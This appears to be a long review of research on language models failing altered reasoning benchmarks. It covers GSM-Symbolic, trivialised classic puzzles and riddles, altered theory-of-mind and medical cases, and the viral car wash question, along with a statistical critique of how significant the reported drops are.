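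All these results come from a few closely related puzzles. Repeating a question 60 times gives a precise score for that question, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

### School word problems with new numbers

In a broader study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into templates. They specified a range of values for each blank and set conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. The table shows some of the results, including those for a further set with an irrelevant clause added to each question.

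| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models scored lower when the names and numbers were changed. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied among the 50 sets of new questions. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesise that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

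### How large a drop can 100 questions detect?

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that chance could account for many of these differences. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right might have scored 92 or 97 on another 100 of the same difficulty. The usual way to check is to divide the difference between two scores by its standard error:

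z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p̄ is the score on all the questions combined. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a model gets 95% on 100 original questions and 88% on 100 new ones. The combined score is 91.5%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.915 × 0.085 × 0.02) = 0.039, and z is 0.07/0.039, or about 1.8. The seven-point drop is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a z of at least 1.96. With 87% on the new questions, z would be 1.98, just above the threshold.

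Even this is a little optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the central limit theorem, would require the new score to fall to 85%. The true drop would have to be larger still, about 12 points, to give an 80% chance of a significant result under the simple formula.

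Using 5,000 new questions lowers the threshold only to roughly 6 points, because the original score still rests on 100 questions. That is still more than the 3.3-point drops of GPT-4o mini and o1-preview. Comparing the answers to each original question and its new version would be more sensitive. If a model solved six questions only in their original form and none only in their new form, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

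Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's test on the published scores and found no significant difference between the original and new questions for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new questions and one did better. Two of these four exceptions are doubtful. The original paper gives the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original ones. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score, which suggests a copying error.

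Most of the models' scores dropped, and a drop can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested seven models together, one from each family. The drop was barely significant when they used the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when they used the smallest (p = 0.078). This is weak evidence of a general decline.

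Larger numbers may explain part of the drop in accuracy. One original question gives a total of 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks for the number of bouncy balls, which is 14. The template for altered versions allows only totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's measured drop of 5.9 points across all 100 questions.

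Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used an analysis that allowed for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change, even without correcting for testing so many models at once. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and allowing for this removed the significant change in 4 of the 8.

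The remaining causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its main weakness was probably calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, anyone who truly understands a question will still solve it when the names change. Gemma 2 9B sometimes didn't, even on questions it had answered correctly in their original form. This is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but weaker evidence that it couldn't reason, because someone can use the right method and still slip. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people rarely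 make such slips on these questions, but they didn't test this.

### Adding an irrelevant clause

The results for questions with an irrelevant clause are much harder to attribute to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185.

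Every model scored significantly lower than on the original questions, according to Ivanova and colleagues. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 60 points, and even o1-preview, the best model, fell from 96% to 77.4%. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, but others improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding what the statements mean. For example, models often multiply when a problem mentions a discount, whatever the context. This explanation fits the kiwi question well, because nothing in the question suggests that small fruit should not count.

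Some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The loaves cost $9 each and the muffins $3, so the expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is a mistake if the question is about the whole purchase, but a reader could reasonably assume that the donation was meant to affect the answer. School problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so the test partly measures whether a model drops an assumption that usually helps.

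### Results for newer models

By late 2024, changing the names and numbers in school word problems had little effect on the strongest models' scores. GPT-4o scored almost the same on the original and the new questions, and o1-mini did slightly better on the new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview also correctly answered nearly every version of the original question about Alice's brother, although contamination may have helped them.

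The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still lists the Alice problem, but the wrong answer it prints comes from Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. The newest OpenAI and DeepSeek models that Nezhurina and colleagues tested date from January 2025, so their results on the harder versions can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail.

Larger changes to the wording still lowered accuracy for some models released in 2025. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and two Llama 4 models on GSM8K questions rewritten to change their meaning as well as their surface details. Accuracy fell by 1% to 3% across all the rewritten questions, though the drop for Grok 3 was not significant. It fell by 12% to 14% on the questions that passed the strictest filter. Changing a question's meaning can make it harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar wording.

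Results on the irrelevant-clause test are harder to update. The 77.4% from o1-preview dates from September 2024, when reasoning modes were new, so it is a poor guide to current models. Długosz and colleagues left this test out of their 2026 rerun, which covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

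## What happens when a famous puzzle is made trivial?

Adding an irrelevant clause leaves a problem about as hard as before, or slightly harder. Malek and colleagues instead made 97 puzzles trivial, and all ten models they tested did worse on the trivial versions than on the hard originals.

Their chameleon puzzle also has a context-shifted version, which keeps the trivialised puzzle's logic but changes the setting so that it no longer resembles the famous original.

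| Version | Starting numbers | What happens at a meeting | Can all end up the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | Two chameleons of different colours both take the third colour | No, the remainders on division by 3 rule it out |
| Trivialised | 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | The same | Yes, purple and yellow pair off |
| Context-shifted | 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans | Fans of two different teams both switch to the third team | Yes, Spurs and Arsenal fans pair off |

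On the trivialised version, o1's faulty argument about remainders happened to give the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, also started from remainders but got the answer wrong. Dividing 47 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, but the model used 1. It therefore wrongly ruled out all 47 chameleons ending up maroon and answered "no", the answer to the original puzzle.

### Scores on the hard and easy versions

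Four people marked the answers by hand because the answer to some puzzles is a strategy rather than a number. The table shows the results for all 97 pairs.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Original (%) | Trivialised (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
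| Gemma 3 27B | No | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | Yes | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

The paper's text gives smaller drops at both ends of the range, 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These don't match the scores in its table, which are shown here.

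Many of the wrong answers clearly came from the original puzzles. In one classic puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third reverses every third one, and so on. At the end, only the 10 lockers with square numbers are open. The trivialised version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but a Gemini model still answered 10.

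In another puzzle, four people and their supplies must cross a river in a boat that holds 100 kg. The trivialised version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly added the weights to get 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. But it then wrote that the group couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings.

A third question describes two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, and asks how many ducks there are. The correct answer is five. The question is adapted from a riddle in which all the birds are ducks and the answer is three. OpenAI's o1 answered three, and explained that "the chicken" was a duck nicknamed Chicken.

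The markers found that 40 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 answers were wrong and reproduced the original solution almost exactly. The same was true of 22 of o1's answers and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Of o1's 39 wrong answers, 32 contained some material found only in the original.

As with Williams and Huckle's questions, the choice of puzzles lowered the scores. The instructions for writing the trivialised versions were to check that large models still got them wrong and to try another edit if the models got them right. This selection can't so easily explain why the wrong answers matched the original puzzles' solutions.

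Some of the answers are also open to dispute. One question asks how many socks a man must take from a dark drawer "to have one sock for each foot". The expected answer is two, because nothing requires the colours to match. o1 said four, which guarantees a matching pair from a drawer with three colours, and many people would want their socks to match.

### The same logic in a new setting

A model might fail a trivialised puzzle because even the easy logic is too hard for it. The context-shifted versions test for this. If a model can work out what happens to the football fans but not the chameleons, the logic can't be the reason it fails.

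Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions of 64 puzzles with short answers that a computer could check. All nine models in this test did better on these versions than on the trivialised puzzles.

| Model | Original (%) | Trivialised (%) | Context-shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
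| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

GPT-4o gained 19 points, or about 12 puzzles, from the change of setting. This is good evidence that the famous wording caused some of the model's errors. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 gained only three or four puzzles each, which would mean little on its own.

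The way the researchers chose the puzzles probably exaggerates the gains. They wanted trivialised puzzles that large models failed. For the context-shifted versions, they had o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite the puzzles, and each model had to write another version if it couldn't solve its own rewrite. The trivialised set therefore favours questions that models get wrong, while the context-shifted set favours questions they get right.

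The models still failed between 20% and 52% of the context-shifted puzzles, even though these no longer used the famous wording. The models may have recognised some of the puzzles in their new setting, or they may tend to overcomplicate any puzzle. Some of the questions may also be less obvious than the researchers intended.

This test also can't rule out that models take an altered version of a famous puzzle for a misquotation and answer the original to be helpful, as a person might. A question about football fans doesn't look like a misquotation, so this habit would produce the same gain as being unable to ignore a remembered solution. But it doesn't explain every error, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the boat's new limit of 300 kg and still planned five crossings.

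On the 64 puzzles, o3 shows no drop, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the trivialised versions. But the 73% is hard to reconcile with its result on the full set, where it solved 85 of the 97 originals. It solved about 47 of the 64 originals, which would leave 38 correct answers among the other 33 puzzles. The researchers must have used new answers or marked them differently, perhaps more strictly for the originals. The missing drop is therefore weak evidence that o3 had overcome the problem.

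Reasoning mode doesn't always help. Malek and colleagues note that models with reasoning did better on the trivialised puzzles overall, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 36% of the 64 right, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash got 53%. The two scored almost equally on the original puzzles. This is the study's closest comparison of one model with and without reasoning, although the two may also differ in other ways.

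One example suggests that longer reasoning can do harm by giving a model more chances to explain away a change to a puzzle. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) alters the puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the new version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without reasoning mode answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as "trivial", took the infertility to be temporary, and gave the Fibonacci answer.

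### Riddles with the trick removed

Malek and colleagues didn't test people on their puzzles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave the same questions to people and to nine models, including some from 2026. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was gone and the literal answer was correct. Here are three of the pairs:

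| Real riddle | Trivialised riddle |
|---|---|
| A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. How? (His horse is called Sunday.) | He leaves on Monday. How? (Monday is the next day.) |
| A horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away. How? (The other end of the rope isn't tied to anything.) | The rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away. How? (The rope is long enough.) |
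| What do you call a fly without wings? (A walk.) | What do you call a fly with wings? (A fly.) |

Each model answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The prompt asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each answer and classified its approach as literal or inventive. An inventive approach relied on a trick such as wordplay or a hidden second meaning.

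The researchers recruited the 100 people through Princeton University's participant pool and gave them course credit or $10. Each person answered three real and three trivialised riddles on campus, on paper, in random order and with no time limit. Two raters marked the answers. The researchers dropped 8 of the 600 answers because the person already knew the riddle, and 19 because the answer was missing or unclear.

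The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the trivialised ones, whereas people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether the models had memorised the real riddles.

| | Real riddles (%) | Trivialised riddles (%) | Real riddles recalled almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
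| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | Not tested |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to the trivialised riddles, the models over-applied, meaning they acted on a constraint, trick or stock solution that the question didn't contain. People made the opposite mistake in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles, which they took literally.

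Scores varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the trivialised riddles, a little above the human average, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the real riddles and the worst on the trivialised ones. The failure was therefore common, but not universal, among leading models in the first half of 2026.

These scores were marked fairly generously. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but found that some had other sensible solutions. For example, they also accepted the answer that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on the day Monday. With only the planned answers accepted, people's score falls from 50.5% to 36.7% on the real riddles and from 80.5% to 77.4% on the trivialised ones. The main pattern stays the same for both people and models.

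### Did the models remember the riddles?

To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left mostly a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears". Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

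That correlation could mean that stronger models are better at both remembering and solving riddles. Another analysis compared recall and accuracy riddle by riddle, controlling for overall differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the trivialised version were 24% lower. If the chance of success had been 50%, it would become about 59% for the original riddle and about 43% for the trivialised one.

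General ability should help with both versions of a riddle, so it can't easily explain effects in opposite directions. Memorisation can, because a remembered answer is right for the original riddle but wrong for the trivialised one. But the effect is modest, and remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved more than twice as many of the trivialised ones.

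Recall also makes the original riddles a poor basis for comparing models with people. Most of the people were apparently seeing the riddles for the first time, while the models had probably been trained on many of them, along with their solutions. The trivialised versions allow a fairer comparison, though the conditions still differed.

### How fair was the comparison with people?

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used reasoning mode, and that they left the models' settings at their defaults except for turning reasoning off in Qwen3.5. These statements can't both be right for either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, reasoning is on by default for both models, and the lowest setting it lists for either is "low".

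The best model on the trivialised riddles therefore probably reasoned before it answered. Reasoning can't fully explain its success, because Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reasoned too and scored only 47.0%. The other seven models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left them little room to notice a mistake. Their scores measure their immediate responses and could understate what they can do with reasoning turned on.

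People also had a hint that the models lacked. Each person saw a mixture of real and trivialised riddles, so someone who had just answered a literal question might suspect that the next one had no trick either. The models received each question separately. A fairer test would give each person only one question, or give the models the same mixture of six questions together.

Having a model mark the answers seems to have mattered less. A person independently marked 240 of them, and the two sets of marks agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.90 for correctness. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

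The questions themselves are a bigger problem. Nine of the 30 trivialised riddles include some form of the question "How is that possible?" In one, a boat is filled with people and has more than a single person on board, and the expected explanation is that it is filled with people. People normally ask this question only when there is something to explain, so it encourages a search for a trick. In another riddle, about when Christmas ends, the expected answer is 25 December, but for people who celebrate the twelve days of Christmas it ends in January.

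However, people who read the same odd questions looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to the trivialised riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. The wording alone can't explain this difference, although the mixture of questions may have made it easier for people to give a plain answer.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models don't evaluate what a problem requires, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. The models did respond to the content of the question, though less than people did, and some much less than others. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the real riddles, and removing the trick lowered that share by 33 points. For people, it fell by about 52 points, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

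### Classic logic puzzles with new answers

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. They use the title phrase to describe a model confidently repeating a remembered solution that no longer fits. Many of the variants are trivial. In one, a man must measure exactly 4 litres to escape, but one of his jugs already contains 4 litres.

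The models were close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. The best of five small open models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 49.7%, well ahead of GPT-4o's 29.5%.

The paper presents some of these results as a comparison of "thinking" and "non-thinking", but it compares different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, and newer models may do better for reasons unrelated to reasoning mode. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, and missed 25 that the older model solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

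The paper's abstract says that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but this comparison is untested because the paper gives no scores for people who tried to solve them. Its "human" accuracy figures are the marks that people gave to the models' answers.

A baseline would be especially useful because some of the questions are unclear. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. The expected answer is that they can't collide because they all go clockwise. The models gave the answer to the original puzzle, a 75% chance of a head-on collision. In one model's explanation, the phrase meant that each ant randomly picks a direction, which is a reasonable reading of a muddled sentence.

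In another question, a condemned man must choose between rooms with raging fires, armed shooters and lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the original, the lions have gone so long without food that they must be dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions, explaining that they would be dead or too weak to be a danger. Three days without food doesn't kill a lion, so the models were clearly giving the stock answer despite the facts. But the expected answer, that the fires are safe because they are in a fireplace, is hardly obvious.

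To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided the small models' explanations into steps and checked whether each step started from a correct premise and whether it reached a correct conclusion.

| Type of step | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Right | About 46–51% |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | About 25–35% together with compounded failures |
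| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | Included in the figure above |
| Lucky | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Restatement | Repeats a clue or an earlier finding | None | About 17–19% |

The most common faults in the premises were too little evidence and assumptions that the puzzle didn't support. The shares are rough estimates because they rest on 50 explanations and an automatic classifier that agreed with people only 71% of the time. They also come from small models and may not hold for leading models.

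The scores of the five small models rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points when the prompt included stricter instructions to read the problem twice, make no assumptions and avoid "memorized solutions". Some of their errors therefore came from careless reading, but even the best of them still failed more than four in ten variants.

Models don't always favour a published puzzle's original solution after the puzzle is changed. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that other solutions became valid alongside the original. A model that remembered the original should have favoured it. But three open models, Qwen3-1.7B, an OLMo model and gpt-oss-20b, chose it only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points more often than predicted from how they search for solutions, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unknown whether the models had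 seen the puzzles in training, and a puzzle from a magazine or website is much less famous than the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. The original solution also remained correct, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can give up a remembered answer that has become wrong.

### Stories about other minds

The same method has exposed language models' weaknesses on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

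GPT-3.5 had done well on the standard version, and some researchers took this as a sign that theory of mind was emerging in language models. Its result on the altered story showed that a correct answer to the standard version was weak evidence of theory of mind. That result is not a good guide to the models of 2026, which are far more capable.

Ullman later applied the idea to pictures. As Fascendini and colleagues recount, he showed models images that resembled famous optical illusions but contained no illusion. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. When the lines really did differ in length, the models still reported an illusion.

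### When the familiar case is a patient

A stock answer to a riddle is harmless, but one in medicine may not be, because a patient can differ from the textbook case in one important detail. In July 2025 Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang published a study of altered medical ethics cases and lateral-thinking puzzles. They put each question to seven models ten times, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Mind Matters (2025). The models often missed the change and gave the familiar answer.

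In one well-known dilemma, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When researchers changed the case so that the parents agreed to the transfusion, many models still advised overriding the parents' refusal.

MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) describes the failures more cautiously, as happening "sometimes", and lists o1 among the models with these blind spots. In a statement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that co-led the study, Soffer argued that the results show why people must stay in charge when hospitals use AI. The study used a few cases chosen for their familiarity, so it shows that the error can occur but not how often it would affect real patients.

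Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, ran a much larger test with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in each pair are almost identical, but the second replaces the key evidence so that a different diagnosis is correct. The name comes from the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar approach can block a better one.

The main measure is how often a model repeats the first diagnosis for the second case, counting only pairs where it got the first case right. This rate was 51.9% for GPT-5, 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 diagnosed the first case correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. On the second case in those 54 pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis in about 28, gave the correct new one in about 16 and named something else in the other 10.

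These questions are not trivial, and even GPT-5, the best of the general models, got only 54.3% of the unaltered cases right. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable, and most of each altered case still comes from a patient with the first disease. A model that repeats its diagnosis may therefore have taken the new evidence into account but given it too little weight, which is a different mistake from reciting a familiar answer. But Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 ignored the key symptom altogether in over 35% of its errors.

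Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. But the study doesn't report how often physicians reach the right diagnosis themselves, so it can't show that they would avoid the same mistakes. It does show that the models' answers understate their knowledge. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. When these models diagnosed the cases themselves, each got both right in fewer than one pair in six.

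## Why do models say to walk to the car wash?

The riddles and medical cases had familiar versions whose answers a model could repeat. A question that spread online in February 2026 had no famous original, yet most models got it wrong. Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

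*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) appeared four days after the post and reported results from Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Eleven of the 53 models said to drive when asked once. When each model was asked ten times, 5 said to drive every time and 33 never did. Some people also get the question wrong. Of 10,000 people asked, 71.5% chose driving.

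Most of the wrong answers explained that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some came close to the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar model gave the right answer in its initial single run, but argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It made the same argument in the ten later runs, but concluded each time that walking was better.

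IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes a split between people who took the failure as proof that AI isn't intelligent and people who blamed an unclear question. Model size and reasoning mode only partly explain the failures. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, said that the models that fail are typically small or have their reasoning mode switched off, but in Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice.

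### A short distance and a hidden constraint

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the question as a conflict between a salient cue and a hidden constraint. The cue is the short distance, which is a good reason to walk on most errands. The constraint, which the question doesn't state, is that the car must be at the car wash. Ordinary requests for advice can have the same structure. For example, the nearest pharmacy may not be able to fill a particular prescription, and the cheapest copy shop may not be able to certify a document.

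*BrainBench* (2026) is a set of 100 brainteasers. Models averaged 40% on its category of questions with unstated physical constraints. According to the paper, models have learned from a huge number of examples that people walk to nearby places, and they fail to apply what they have learned about car washes. If so, a model's answer should change with the distance even when distance is irrelevant.

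### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They didn't have the models write an answer. They added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities of the next word being "walk" or "drive". The score at distance d is

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means "walk" and "drive" are equally likely. At 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely, and below 0, "drive" is more likely. The researchers asked the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking to a coffee shop makes sense if it is near.

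If the constraint settled the matter, the score for the car wash would stay below 0 at every distance. In the ideal case it would be a flat line, because no distance changes the fact that the car has to come along. If the constraint were only one consideration among others, the curve for the car wash would have the same shape as the curve for coffee, but lower by some amount δ:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

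| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for the car wash at 10 m | First distance tested at which it drives for coffee | First distance tested at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
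| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The results fit the second description. In every model the two curves fell in much the same way as the distance grew, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The constraint lowered the score by 2.0 to 10.1 on average, depending on the model. Even a shift of 2.0 makes driving about seven times as likely relative to walking, so the purpose of the trip had a substantial effect on the scores. But six of the seven models favoured walking so strongly at short distances that the shift wasn't enough to change their answer to driving. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking when the car wash was a kilometre away.

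GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving in all six wordings of the question. Li and colleagues argue that it was right for the wrong reason. It had little bias towards walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to make it favour driving.

The slope of GPT-OSS-120B's curve is weak evidence for this. A long distance is a second reason to drive, so even a model that fully accounted for the constraint could favour driving more strongly as the distance grew. Its curve would only have to stay on the driving side of 0, as GPT-OSS-120B's did for the car wash. Two other results are stronger evidence. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking at 10 metres and switched to driving only at 100. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for an explanation along with the choice, it chose driving to the car wash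 in only one run out of ten.

The sweep also had the models choose without writing anything first. Several of them can reason at length, and the curves don't show what they would choose after doing so.

Models sometimes answer correctly when a question has a hidden constraint. In another sweep, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the person needed, and the researchers varied its price from $0 to $500. Five of the six models tested chose the suitable business at every price. The curves still resembled those for a question without the constraint, but the constraint shifted them enough to keep the answer right.

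### Which constraints do models miss?

To see how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions. The tempting option in these prompts was nearer, quicker or cheaper, or had a name that seemed to fit the task. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint ruled that option out. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers.

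| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedural | The shop must be open | 81.7 |
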